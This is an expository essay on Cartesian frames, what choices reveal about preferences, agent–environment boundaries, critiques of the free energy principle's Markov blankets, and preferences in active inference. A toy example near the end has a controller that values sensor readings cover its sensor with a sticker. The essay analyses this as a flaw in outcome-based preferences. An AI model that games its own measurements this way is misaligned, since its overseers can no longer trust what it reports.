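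### What the umbrella reveals

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* says that frames describe what an agent could do, and that utility functions might be added later. *Cartesian Frames*, a paper for philosophers by Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), lists adding probabilities over the environment's options as future work. The calculations below add both utilities and probabilities to the umbrella frame. In them, rain has a probability of 0.5 whatever the person does, and the utilities are 6 for ur, 0 for nr, 7 for us and 10 for ns.

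| Policy | Rain | Sun | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry if it rains | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Always carry | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Never carry | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Carry only if sunny | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |

If we add 100 to both rainy worlds, so that the person adores rain, every policy gains 50 and the scores become 58, 56.5, 55 and 53.5. The order stays the same, as it would for any other constant, positive or negative. We therefore can't infer from the person's choices in this frame how much they like rain.

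Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves a single arbitrary zero point because it assumes that the agent can compare any two gambles, including guaranteed rain and guaranteed sun. In the umbrella frame, the agent never chooses between these two. The rainy and sunny columns have no worlds in common, so each has its own arbitrary zero point, which doesn't affect any choice.

The choices do reveal how the person compares worlds within a column. If they can't see the weather, and rain has probability p, carrying the umbrella is better when 6p + 7(1 − p) > 10(1 − p), that is, when p > 1/3. An observer who knows the forecasts the person relies on can look for the probability of rain at which they start to carry the umbrella. A threshold of 1/3 means that having the umbrella in the rain is worth twice as much as being without it in the sun. But if the person can look out of the window, the best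 policy is to carry the umbrella only in rain, whatever the forecast. Their choice then shows which option is better in each kind of weather, but not by how much, so an observer can learn less about an agent's preferences when the agent has more information.

### When a preference makes a difference

The same calculation works for any property S. Adding a constant c to the utility of every world with S raises an option's expected utility by c times the probability that the option leads to such a world. The ranking of the options can change only if that probability differs between them.

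If S is observable, every column lies wholly inside or wholly outside it, so the probability of S can't differ between options. A preference for or against an observable property therefore doesn't affect any choice by itself. If S is controllable, one option leads to it with probability 1 and another with probability 0, so a large enough c will reverse the order of those two options. This means a strong enough preference about a controllable property can always show in the agent's choices.

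Many properties depend on both the agent's choice and the world outside it. Suppose a person can't see the weather but prefers to have an umbrella if it's raining and not to have one if it's dry. If the chance of rain is 50%, carrying the umbrella and leaving it at home are equally likely to match the weather, so this preference makes no difference to the choice. If the chance of rain is 70%, carrying it matches the weather 70% of the time and leaving it at home 30%, so the preference favours carrying it.

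A liking for rain can also show in the person's choices once they can avoid it. A fifth row could represent leaving the umbrella at home and taking a train to the coast, where it is always sunny. Both cells of this row are ns, so the trip scores 10, while the best of the other policies, "carry if it rains", scores 8. Adding c to the two rainy worlds raises that policy's score to 8 + c/2 and doesn't change the trip's, so the person will choose "carry if it rains" over the trip if c is more than 4. Whether they get rained on is no longer observable, because the rainy column now contains a sunny world. It isn't controllable either, because they can prevent it but can't ensure it.

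Garrabrant also considers a third column, in which a meteor destroys everything before the person is born. Every row has the same world, m, in that column. Because the meteor might strike, the person can no longer ensure that they carry an umbrella, and they control nothing. Their choices still reveal their preferences about umbrellas, because some options make an umbrella more likely than others. But the utility of m adds the same amount to every option, so the person will make the same choices whether they dread the meteor or long for it.

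All of this assumes that each column has the same probability whichever row the agent picks. Newcomb's problem, which Garrabrant and colleagues use to introduce their matrices, gives a reason to doubt that assumption. An agent can take an opaque box, or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor put a larger sum, x, in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The columns are "full" and "empty". If the agent assigns each column the same probability under both options, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 however large x is, so its choice doesn't show how much it would value a full box.

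Some decision theorists hold that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If such an agent thinks the predictor is right 90% of the time, and a full opaque box holds x dollars, the opaque box alone is worth 0.9x and both boxes are worth 0.1x + 1,000. The agent takes only the opaque box when x is above $1,250, so its choice does depend on the value of a full box. The preferences an observer can infer from a choice therefore depend partly on the agent's decision theory.

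Which preferences can show also depends on when the agent chooses. A row can be a policy for a whole chess game, an example Shah uses to explain how frames handle sequences of moves. In Alice's frame for the complete game, Bob's first move is not observable, because her own first move can't depend on it. Once she has opened, the modeller can move her opening out of the agent and into the environment (Garrabrant calls this externalising), and in the new frame Bob's first move is observable. As the game goes on, Alice controls less and observes more. By the third move she may badly wish she had opened differently, but her opening is now the same whatever she does, and the wish has no effect on how she plays the rest of the game. She might open differently next time, but that is a choice in another frame.

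### Coarser and finer worlds

The modeller also decides how much detail each world contains. Let p be a function from W to a set V of coarser worlds, where each coarse world stands for one or more detailed ones. Replacing every cell w with p(w) gives a new frame with the same rows and columns. A utility function on V gives the same number to all the worlds that p merges, so it can't represent a preference among them.

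For example, suppose V records only whether the person ends up wet or dry. "Always carry" and "carry if it rains" both give dry in either weather, and the other two policies both give wet in rain and dry in sun. Garrabrant and colleagues treat options that have the same result in every column as the same option, so the four policies become two, and the model can no longer represent a preference for carrying nothing in the sun. Similarly, the agents in the previous section that care about their own actions need worlds that record those actions, such as whether a machine that wants to twitch has twitched.

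Garrabrant and colleagues connect this with what the statistician Leonard Savage called the problem of small worlds. People decide using simplified descriptions, and the best option in a simplified description may not be the best in a fuller one. "Always carry" is as good as any policy if only wet and dry count, but in the full frame it scores 6.5 and "carry if it rains" scores 8.

Some simplifications lose nothing the agent cares about. In another of their examples, a person enjoys apples and oranges equally, at level 2, and chocolate more, at level 3. The environment has four options: only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. The person either asks for chocolate or doesn't. If the modeller replaces each snack with its level of enjoyment, the environment's four options reduce to two, one with chocolate available and one without. The model no longer records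 which fruit the person gets, but the person has no preference between them.

Coarsening affects control and observation differently. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020), a later essay in Garrabrant's series, considers properties that can be expressed at both levels of detail, meaning that p never merges a world that has the property with one that lacks it. It shows that such a property is controllable in the detailed frame exactly when it is controllable in the coarse one. If the property is observable in the detailed frame, it is also observable in the coarse one, but some properties are observable only in the coarse frame.

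In Garrabrant's example, an AI system has to say whether a number is prime. It can work out the answer and then give the right or the wrong one, getting hot either way. It can say "prime" or "not prime" without thinking and stay cool. Or it can get hot by wasting energy and then say "prime" or "not prime". If the worlds include heat, primality is not observable, because observing it would require an option that says "prime" to primes and "not prime" to other numbers while staying cool. If the worlds don't include heat, working out the answer and giving it correctly is the option that combines the two thoughtless ones, so primality is observable.

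An observer whose worlds leave out heat can be misled about the system's preferences. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 to the system, that the heat from working it out reduces that value by h, and that half of the numbers are prime. Working out the answer is then worth 1 − h and always saying "prime" is worth 0.5 on average, so if h is above 0.5 the system will say "prime" to everything. The observer sees a system that could have been right every time but was right only half the time, and would naturally but wrongly conclude that it doesn't care about being right.

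### Partitions and factorisations

So far it has been obvious that the rows come from the person and the columns from the sky. Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) examines what we divide when we separate an agent from its environment. It starts with a world of objects, such as atoms or grid cells, each of which can be in various states. Let r be the set of objects, and let S now be the state space, the set of all ways to give every object a state.

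One way to specify an agent is to list its objects. This is a partition, r = a ⊔ e, where a contains the agent's objects, e contains all the others, and ⊔ means they don't overlap. Another way is to specify the agent's possible states. This is a factorisation, S = A × E, in which each state of the world pairs a state of the agent with a state of the environment, and every such pair is possible.

Every partition produces a factorisation. Let A be the set of all ways to assign states to the objects in a, and let E be the same for the objects in e. Choosing one member of A and one of E gives every object a state. With three two-state objects, one of which belongs to the agent, A has 2 members and E has 4, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 combined states.

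A factorisation need not come from a partition. If the umbrella and the sky are objects with two states each, the four worlds factorise into the state of the umbrella and the state of the sky, as in the first table. But they also factorise into the state of the sky and whether the umbrella matches it, because those two facts determine the world and all four combinations are possible. Whether they match is not the state of either object, so no partition of the objects yields this second factorisation. An agent with matching as its own factor would choose between matching and not matching, which at even odds have expected utilities of 8 and 3.5, so a preference for matching could show in its choice. The agent in the first table has the same four worlds and could have the same utilities, but at even odds that preference can't affect what it does.

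Frames in general are less strict than factorisations, because the same world can appear in several cells. The frame with four policies, for example, has eight cells but only four worlds. An agent needs this repetition to observe anything, because observing requires a row that copies parts of two others. An exact factorisation can't have such a row, since every cell holds a different world.

Garrabrant usually prefers to start from the state space because he thinks that, in the interesting cases, the world isn't already divided into objects. One can list the atoms in a rabbit, but it is much less clear which objects make up a gene, a meme or an algorithm. He also argues that someone who starts with objects has already done half the work of finding boundaries, though he admits that this argument is weaker than it sounds. He once hoped to find a single underlying factorisation that all the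 others would fit, but no longer expects one to exist.

One of his hard cases is an organism whose environment predicts it, as in Newcomb's problem. If the agent is a particular body, the contents of the opaque box belong to the environment. If the agent is instead an algorithm, and the predictor runs the same algorithm, the agent's option determines both the prediction and the choice. There is then only one column, in which the row for taking only the opaque box leads to x and the row for taking both boxes leads to $1,000. The algorithm, unlike the body, controls whether the box is full, so the value of a full box now affects the choice without the agent having to treat its choice as evidence about the box.

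### Thin and thick boundaries

A thin boundary contains nothing, so everything is either inside or outside. A thick boundary is the overlap between the inside and the outside.

A simple example has three cells in a row, each of which is 0 or 1. The agent is the first and second cells, and the environment is the second and third. The agent and the environment each have four states, which makes sixteen pairs, but only the eight pairs in which both have the same value for the middle cell are possible, so the state space is smaller than A × E. Once the middle cell, which is the boundary, is fixed, the first and third cells can vary independently. In general, if A_b and E_b are the sets of agent and environment states compatible with boundary state b, the state space is the union of A_b × E_b over all b. Pearl's Markov blanket has a similar structure, but independence here concerns which combinations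 are possible, not how probable they are.

A thick boundary blurs the distinction between preferences about the environment and preferences about oneself. If a sensor is in the overlap between agent and environment, a utility function that depends only on the sensor is about both. Garrabrant likes to think of the boundary as both inside and outside, but accepts that one could also define it as neither. Thick boundaries also don't fit directly into a Cartesian frame, which needs a world for every pair of agent and environment options. The modeller has to assign the boundary to one side or let both sides influence it through some rule.

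The AI researcher Andrew Critch, who was developing his own theory of boundaries, replied that he didn't want to reserve the word "boundary" for divisions of physical objects, because social boundaries, for instance, rarely follow the positions of particles. He suggested "part" and "partition" for dividing objects, and "factor" and "factorisation" for dividing states. A boundary can then be a part, as in v ⊔ b ⊔ e, or a factor, as in V × B × E, where v and V stand for the agent's interior. For the three cells, V × B × E gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. These are the same eight as before, but the middle cell is now a third factor instead of an overlap.

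Garrabrant agreed about "boundary" but decided against Critch's suggestion to rename Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorisations". He also conceded that his approach could not express the direction of influence across a boundary, which became central to Critch's theory.

### Where the options come from

A Cartesian frame assumes that the agent can choose, so, as Shah points out, one can't apply it directly to deterministic physical laws. If the laws and the starting conditions determine whether the person takes the umbrella, only one row could have happened. The frame with only that row is the bystander's, in which no preference shows. The other rows describe the situation as the person sees it while deciding.

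The definition also doesn't restrict what can count as an agent. Shah picks an unnatural case, in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight and the ice sheets "choose" whether to melt. If both happen, the world is hot; if only one happens, it is neutral; and if neither happens, it is cool. Under Garrabrant's definitions, the atmosphere can prevent a hot world, and it can also ensure one that is at least neutral. A modeller could add utilities and work out which of the atmosphere's preferences would show in its choices, but this would not be evidence that the atmosphere has preferences.

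Frames are also poorly suited to logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that already follow from what one knows. Suppose the AI system in the earlier example has to say whether 8,633 is prime. Before doing the arithmetic, it has to consider both columns. But 8,633 is 89 × 97, so the "prime" column describes impossible worlds, and W contains no worlds that could fill its cells. Rows can have the same problem. An agent that has proved that it will leave its umbrella at home still has to compare this with taking the umbrella, although the worlds in which it takes the umbrella contradict its proof. Garrabrant considers extending frames to logical uncertainty a major open problem.

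## Does a Markov blanket show where an organism or agent ends?

In Pearl's definition, a Markov blanket surrounds whichever variables a modeller chooses to put inside. The free energy principle, which Karl Friston and his collaborators have developed since 2006, makes the stronger claim that anything that persists as a distinct thing has a Markov blanket, and that an observer can interpret the states behind the blanket as beliefs about the world beyond it. If this is right, organisms have boundaries that we can discover, and a modeller who draws them elsewhere is mistaken.

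*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) derives the principle step by step. The principle describes what things must do given that they exist, whereas many theories in biology describe what things must do in order to exist. Friston and colleagues compare it to the principle of least action in physics and accept that no experiment could refute it as a piece of mathematics. Experiments can only show whether real organisms meet its assumptions.

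### From a steady state to a belief

An unheated house is a useful example because it is clearly not an agent. We can describe it with four temperatures: those of the outdoor air, the outer face of the wall, the inner face of the wall, and the indoor air.

The derivation starts from an equation for how the system changes:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω.

Here x is the list of all the variables, f(x) is the flow (how fast each variable would change without any noise), and ω is the noise. The first assumption is that the noise is normally distributed and changes so much faster than x that knowing the noise at one moment doesn't help predict it at the next.

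The second assumption is that the system has a steady state. The temperatures still go up and down, but the probability p(x) of each combination of them stays the same. This can only be approximately true of an organism, because organisms grow, age and die. Friston and colleagues require a steady state only over the timescale on which the system exists.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a state's probability, −ln p(x). A state with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61. In a steady state, the system's flow has two main parts. One moves the system towards more probable states. The other, called solenoidal flow, circulates among equally probable states, as a marble circles the inside of a bowl without rising or falling.

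The third assumption is that the variables fall into four groups, with limits on which groups can influence which:

- External states (η) and sensory states (s) change in a way that depends only on η, s and the active states (a).
- Active states (a) and internal states (μ) change in a way that depends only on s, a and μ.

External and internal states therefore never influence each other directly. In a single cell, the internal states belong to the cell's contents, the sensory states to the membrane's surface, and the active states to the filaments beneath it that move the cell. In the house, the outer face of the wall is sensory and the inner face is active.

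Next comes the independence condition, which makes the sensory and active states a Markov blanket:

p(η, μ | s, a) = p(η | s, a) · p(μ | s, a).

Anyone who knows the temperatures of both faces of the wall then learns nothing more about the outdoor air from the indoor air. Friston and colleagues derive this condition from the limits on influence, but they need a fourth assumption to do so, which is that solenoidal flow doesn't couple the active and internal states to the sensory and external ones. (A footnote also excludes cases in which several non-zero terms happen to cancel.)

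The last step turns a correlation into a belief. Suppose that when the outer face of the wall is 4 degrees warmer than usual, the outdoor air is most likely 6 degrees warmer and the indoor air most likely 2 degrees warmer, and that these proportions hold at every temperature. The most likely outdoor difference is then three times the most likely indoor difference. Friston and colleagues define a distribution q as the probability of the external states given the sensory states, and use the most likely internal state as its label. They call this definition stipulative. It requires each label to correspond to a single distribution, and they say the thing must have more internal states, and more active states, than sensory ones. The house example simplifies this by having only one of each.

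Variational free energy is then

F = −ln p(s, a, μ) + D(q ‖ p(η | s, a, μ)),

where D is the KL divergence. Statisticians reduce F when they fit an approximate belief q to data. Here q equals the true conditional distribution by definition, so the divergence is zero and F is just the surprisal of the thing's own states. The part of the flow that moves the thing towards its more probable states therefore also reduces free energy, and the thing behaves as if it were inferring what is outside.

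Nothing in the house calculates the outdoor temperature, so "inference" here is only a new name for a correlation between the room and the weather. Friston and colleagues have more complicated systems in mind, and they expect the principle to be useful when a scientist adds a specific model of how an organism's sensations arise, which experiments can test and may show to be wrong.

### Gaps in the derivation

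In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) examine Friston's original 2013 argument and some of its successors. They notice that these works define a blanket in two ways, one based on which variables influence which and the other on the independence condition. They prove that neither definition implies the other.

One of their counterexamples has a single variable of each kind:

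- dη/dt = −η − ⅔s − ⅔a + noise
- ds/dt = −⅔η − s − ⅔a + noise
- da/dt = −⅔s − a − ⅔μ + noise
- dμ/dt = −⅔s − ⅔a − μ + noise

The external variable η has no direct effect on a or μ, and μ has none on η or s. Yet in the steady state that Biehl and colleagues calculate, η and μ are correlated when s and a are fixed, with a partial correlation of about 0.15.

Such correlations can arise because the blanket's present state doesn't record its past. Suppose a hot afternoon warms a wall, the wall warms the room, and the wall then cools. The room and the air outside may both still be warm, and the wall's present temperature doesn't explain why. Pearl's rule for finding blankets avoids this problem because it applies to graphs without loops, in which each moment has its own copy of every variable.

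In the second counterexample, the inside and outside influence each other directly, though weakly, but are still independent given the sensory and active states. The independence condition can therefore hold even when some influence bypasses the boundary, and the first counterexample shows that it can fail when none does.

A later version of the argument assumes both the limits on influence and strict limits on solenoidal flow. Biehl and colleagues show that the four groups then form a chain, in which external states interact with sensory states, sensory with active, and active with internal. Sensory states therefore have no direct effect on internal states, nor active states on external ones. The wall of the house is such a chain, with its inner face as the active states. This description is physically sound, but it is hard to see the inner face of a wall as the means by which a room acts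 on the weather.

Biehl and colleagues also construct systems in which no suitable set of beliefs exists when each belief is labelled with the actual internal state, as the 2013 argument requires. Even when a suitable set exists, the beliefs may be badly wrong. The argument concludes that the divergence between the belief and the true distribution is at its minimum, zero, because its slope with respect to the internal and active states is zero. But if the slope is zero everywhere, the divergence is constant with respect to those states and need not be zero. In one of their examples, it can be arbitrarily large.

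Newer versions, including the derivation above, label each belief with the most likely internal state given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues accept that this avoids their counterexamples to the belief step, but the label then depends on the actual internal state only through the blanket. If someone leaves the oven on and the room warms by 5 degrees, the most likely indoor temperature given the state of the wall may hardly change, so the belief that the theory attributes to the house may hardly change either. The independence condition also implies that, once the state of the wall is known, the actual indoor temperature gives no further information about the weather. It therefore seems at least as reasonable to attribute the belief to the wall as to the room.

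Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, respond by discussing solenoidal coupling and the difference between exact and approximate inference. The 2022 derivation states its restrictions on solenoidal flow and makes the belief match the true distribution by definition. This repairs the logic, but a definition can't show that anything in an organism makes the two match.

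The 2022 derivation also includes a version that needs no steady state. Given the starting conditions and the complete history of the blanket, the internal history is independent of the external one. This follows from the limits on influence alone, so Biehl and colleagues' first counterexample does not refute it. However, the independence depends on the blanket's complete history, and an organism's current sensory input is usually a small part of that.

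### How narrow the conditions are

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) study linear systems with noise and weak coupling, the simplest relevant class. They find that the independence condition and the restrictions on solenoidal flow hold only in a very narrow range of parameters, so counterexamples are common in this class. The systems that qualify lack the asymmetries between perception and action that living things normally have. An animal, for example, doesn't act on its surroundings in the same way as they act on it.

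Their other objection is that some versions of the argument treat the average rate of change, over all the occasions when the blanket is in a given state, as the rate at which the average state changes. Suppose the wall of the house is at 15 degrees every morning, when the room is warming by one degree an hour, and every evening, when it is cooling by one degree an hour. The average rate of change with the wall at 15 degrees is zero, although the room's temperature is never steady then. Predicting what the room will do requires knowing what happened earlier, which the average leaves out.

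Proponents have since proposed a weaker reading, on which a system performs inference only on average. Aguilera and colleagues reply that this would reveal little about any individual. Similarly, a population's behaviour might maximise reproductive success on average, but that wouldn't let us predict what one animal does next.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, but argue that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret surprisal and free energy, particularly their gradients and where their minima lie. They also credit the critique with improving understanding of the principle's scope. Aguilera and colleagues prove nothing about nonlinear systems, which include most living ones, but they expect the conditions to be even harder to meet there because stronger and more complicated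 interactions tend to couple the inside to the outside.

### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

In *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that even if mathematicians repaired every step, it wouldn't follow that a blanket is a physical boundary. They call a blanket in a statistical model a Pearl blanket and one that is supposed to exist in the world a Friston blanket.

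The difference shows up if the modeller of the house forgets a window. The wall is a complete blanket in the model, but in the real house heat also goes through the glass, so the room shares information with the weather that the wall doesn't carry. The Pearl blanket correctly describes the model, and the mathematics of blankets wouldn't reveal that the model is wrong about the house.

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this leaves proponents with a dilemma. If proponents keep to Pearl's definition, their mathematics is sound but doesn't show where minds or organisms end. To show that, they need further premises about what exists, and their conclusions then depend mostly on those premises. Bruineberg and colleagues list cases where blankets have been used to settle disputes about the limits of the mind and of living systems, and even to support the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the Earth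 as something like an organism.

They also separate two research programmes. In "inference with a model", a scientist uses a model with blankets to study a system, or asks what model an animal's brain might use. In "inference within a model", the organism itself is a model of its environment, and its blanket is where the organism ends. The first programme's successes aren't evidence for the second. This seems right to me as far as the mathematics goes, though a defender could argue that the extra premises are true.

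Two recent works on the theory of life agree that a Markov blanket describes something that other processes produce. *A Matter of Time* (2026) treats blankets as redescriptions of dependencies that an organism's own organisation has already produced, and denies that having one makes a system alive, autonomous or an agent. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) is more favourable to blankets, holding that the blanket and the constant activity that preserves an organism's goals give the organism a rudimentary self. But it also holds that processes such as self-organisation generate the boundary, which the blanket describes formally. On both views, a biologist would have to look at what the organism does to maintain itself, as well as at which variables are independent.

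### A test on chemical spots

In 1993 the physicist John Pearson showed that the Gray–Scott model, a simple model of two reacting chemicals, produces spots that grow and divide. When the spots are crowded, they compete for one of the chemicals and some die. They are compact and exchange material with their surroundings, so they seem good candidates for having Markov blankets. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, preprint, October 2026) tests whether the spots have them.

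The simulation runs on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and each spot has a radius of about 20 pixels. One chemical, the substrate, enters everywhere at a constant rate. The other, the activator, uses up substrate to make more of itself, and the spots are regions where the activator is concentrated. For each spot, Pearson takes the average concentration of activator in its core as the internal state, and the average in a ring 24 pixels wide just outside the spot as the external state. The first candidate for a blanket is the flux, the net amount of each chemical that diffuses across the spot's edge.

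In 96,315 observations of spots from one long run, the correlation between inside and outside was −0.240, or −0.190 with flux held fixed. Squaring these correlations gives the shared variance. Holding flux fixed removed about 38% of it, whereas holding a true blanket fixed would remove all of it. Three further sets of shorter runs gave between 38% and 40%.

A correlation measures only linear relationships, so Pearson also estimated the mutual information between the inside and the outside. Conditioning on flux, the supposed blanket, made them more dependent, raising the mutual information by 73%, from 0.075 nats with no conditioning to 0.130 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

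This happens because flux is a collider, a common effect of two causes. Diffusion across an edge depends on the difference between the concentrations on its two sides. Among spots where the concentration is 0.2 higher just inside the edge than just outside, an inside concentration of 0.3 implies an outside concentration of 0.1, even if the two are unrelated among spots in general. Pearson therefore tried the concentrations at the edge itself, which are not a common effect of this kind. Conditioning on them reduced the dependence by 19%, to 0.061 nats, which is still far from screening.

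A thick boundary separated the spot's interior from its surroundings much better. Pearson took a band of the field around the spot, conditioned on the flux and on summaries of the chemicals in the band, and measured how much the interior still depended on a ring beyond the band. Pearson also applied this procedure to "placebo" disks, which were spot-sized areas in the gaps between spots.

| Remaining dependence (nats) | No band | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band | 40-pixel band |
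|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Placebo disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

(Mutual information can't be negative, so the values below zero are estimation errors.) A band about as thick as a spot's radius screens the spot from everything Pearson measured beyond the band. An empty patch of the field also has a blanket, and it is thinner. Chemicals that spread by diffusion affect distant places only through nearby ones, so a thick enough band should screen almost any region. The spots do have blankets in this sense, but searching the field for blankets wouldn't single them out.

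Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots, which rises before a spot divides and falls afterwards. A much cruder measure, the difference between a spot's profile and the average spot's profile, follows almost the same curve over 689 divisions, so the rise and fall need not mean that spots infer anything about their surroundings. The model's equations contain no terms for beliefs, or even for insides and outsides.

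The test has limits, most of which Pearson lists. It covers one model in one regime, and it uses only states at single instants, whereas the history-based version of the free energy principle lets the blanket include past states. The simulation lacks the noise that Friston's construction requires. The use of single averages for the internal and external states is a less serious limit. Averaging can only lose information, so with the same candidate blanket, a fuller description of the inside and outside would show at least as much dependence between them. A fuller description of the edge, however, might screen them from each other better.

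### Blankets that leak and blankets that move

Since exact screening is so rare, some theorists treat screening as a matter of degree. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) defines a density at each point in space, from 0 to 1, that measures how independent the inside and outside are given a local blanket. Possati argues that inference is possible only where this density is below 1, because at 1 no information gets across. The free energy principle would then hold only in some regions.

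This reverses the usual account, in which inference requires perfect screening, and the argument seems to confuse independence given the blanket with outright independence. Complete screening rules out only information that bypasses the blanket. A perfectly screened room can still be warm on warm days, because the wall carries the information. Friston and colleagues make the distinction themselves, noting that two sets of states that were independent outright would be two separate systems.

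The idea of a graded blanket doesn't depend on that argument. One way to grade a blanket is by the fraction of the dependence it removes. By that measure, the concentrations at the edge of Pearson's spots would score 0.19. Flux would score −0.73, so anyone who wants a scale from 0 to 1 has to decide how to handle colliders.

Another problem is that a fixed list of blanket variables can't follow an organism that moves or replaces its material, an objection raised by the AI researcher Abram Demski. The algorithm in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, by Beck and Ramstead, deals with this by giving every small element of a system a label (internal, blanket or external) that can change over time. An element can't go directly from internal to external, so a molecule that leaves a cell has to be labeled as blanket on its way out.

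Finding blankets is NP-hard even when nothing moves, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Beck and Ramstead avoid a full search by assuming that a few large-scale variables summarise the whole system. As Possati (2026) describes the procedure in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, these variables follow a linear rule, x(t) = A·x(t − 1) + noise, and the entries of the matrix A that would let the inside and outside influence each other directly are fixed at zero. The algorithm repeatedly revises the labels, estimates the large-scale variables and adjusts the rule to improve the model's fit to the data.

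Because this procedure assumes the zeros from the start, it finds the best blanket for the data without testing whether the system has one. A good fit would be stronger evidence of a blanket if a model without the zeros, suitably penalized for its extra complexity, explained the data no better. Even then, the placebo disks are a reason to check whether the algorithm also finds blankets where none exist.

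### What a blanket leaves open about goals

If a system has a blanket and we know where it is, we know which variables the system can sense and act through. These variables limit what the system can respond to and affect, but they don't give us any ranking of outcomes.

The linear systems that Aguilera and colleagues study make this easy to see. They follow the equation

dx/dt = J(x − ρ) + noise,

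where the matrix J describes how the variables influence one another and ρ is the state around which the system settles. Whether the system has a Markov blanket depends on J and on the noise. It doesn't depend on ρ, because changing ρ moves every average but leaves the correlations as they were. If a heating system obeys this equation, someone can turn its dial from 18 degrees to 25 without altering its blanket at all.

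A blanket also does not determine what a system's preferences are about. The two controllers had the same sensor and switch, but one valued a reading of 20 and the other valued a room temperature of 20, so only the first put a sticker over the sensor.

Possati's work on design faces the same difficulty. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm finds the surface that best fits the data, but a designer wants a surface that does a particular job, so Possati adds requirements, each with a target, a tolerance and a weight. Suppose the outside of a cup should be at 40 degrees, give or take 5, with a weight of 2. A design that the model predicts will reach 52 degrees gets a penalty of 2 × (12 − 5) = 14. The algorithm can then trade this penalty against its fit to the data, but the designer chooses the 40, the 5 and the 2. Active inference, the theory of behaviour built on the free energy principle, gets its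 ranking of outcomes by adding prior preferences, a probability distribution over outcomes that the agent acts to bring about.

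## How are preferences defined in active inference?

In active inference, modellers usually write the distribution of an agent's prior preferences as C. If C gives warm sensations a probability of 0.9 and cold ones 0.1, the agent tries to act so that its sensations are warm about nine times out of ten.

The agent also has a model of how its sensations arise, which lists hidden states, such as the real temperature of the room, and gives the probability of each outcome in each state. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), a survey of the theory, treats the outcomes as the sensory states of the agent's Friston blanket, through which the outside affects the inside. The hidden states are part of the agent's model and may not correspond to anything beyond the blanket.

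Preferences in active inference are usually about outcomes, with good reason, because the agent receives outcomes directly but has to infer hidden states. Its list of hidden states may also change as it learns.

### Risk and ambiguity

A policy in active inference is a planned sequence of actions, whereas elsewhere in decision theory it is usually a rule for responding to events. The agent gives each policy π a score, its expected free energy, and favours the policies with the lowest scores:

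G(π) = D(q(o | π) ‖ C(o)) + Σ_h q(h | π) · H[p(o | h)].

Here o is an outcome, h is a hidden state, q stands for the agent's predictions, and p(o | h) is the probability of outcome o given hidden state h.

The first term is risk, the KL divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. The second is ambiguity, the average uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. H is entropy, the average surprisal of a distribution. At any given temperature, the readings of a thermometer that is right nine times out of ten have an entropy of 0.325 nats, compared with zero for a perfect thermometer.

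An agent that minimises ambiguity has a reason to turn on the light in a dark room, because what it sees will then depend more reliably on what is there. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), an agent can learn for certain whether a location has food only by being there, so minimising ambiguity draws it towards food even before its preferences are taken into account.

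### Preferences over hidden states

The modeller can instead define C over hidden states, as Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, do. Risk then compares the states the agent predicts with the states it prefers. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* gives the relation between the two versions:

risk over states = risk over outcomes + the expected divergence between q(h | o, π) and p(h | o).

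The extra term compares what the agent would infer from an outcome under its policy with what its preferred distribution implies about that outcome. The survey treats this term as roughly zero when it replaces states with outcomes.

The sticker over the sensor shows when that is unsafe. Suppose C gives 0.9 to a warm room, 0.09 to a cold room and 0.01 to a cold room with a sticker that makes the sensor read warm. The implied preference for a warm reading is 0.91. Heating the room and applying the sticker both guarantee a warm reading, so both have a risk over outcomes of ln(1/0.91), or 0.094 nats. Over hidden states, heating has a risk of ln(1/0.9), or 0.105, and the sticker has a risk of ln(1/0.01), or 4.605. Nearly all of the sticker's risk comes from the term that the approximation drops. (The agent's model has to contain stickers for this to work, much as Hibbard's agents need accurate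 models.)

### Matching a distribution and maximising a utility

This example again uses an agent that prefers warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1, and assumes no ambiguity. The agent can choose among four heaters that differ in reliability.

| Chance of warm | Expected log-preference | Entropy of outcomes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 90% | −0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
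| 50% | −1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| 0% | −2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |

The agent chooses the heater that fails one time in ten because that heater's outcomes match C exactly. An agent that maximised expected utility, with ln C as its utility function, would choose the heater that always works.

*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) calls these the divergence objective and the evidence objective. Risk equals the negative expected log-preference minus the entropy of the outcomes, so an agent that minimises risk also tries to keep its outcomes varied. In one simulation where the preferred distribution has two peaks, the agent with the evidence objective predicts outcomes concentrated in a spike at the higher peak, while the agent with the divergence objective reproduces both peaks almost perfectly in its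 predictions.

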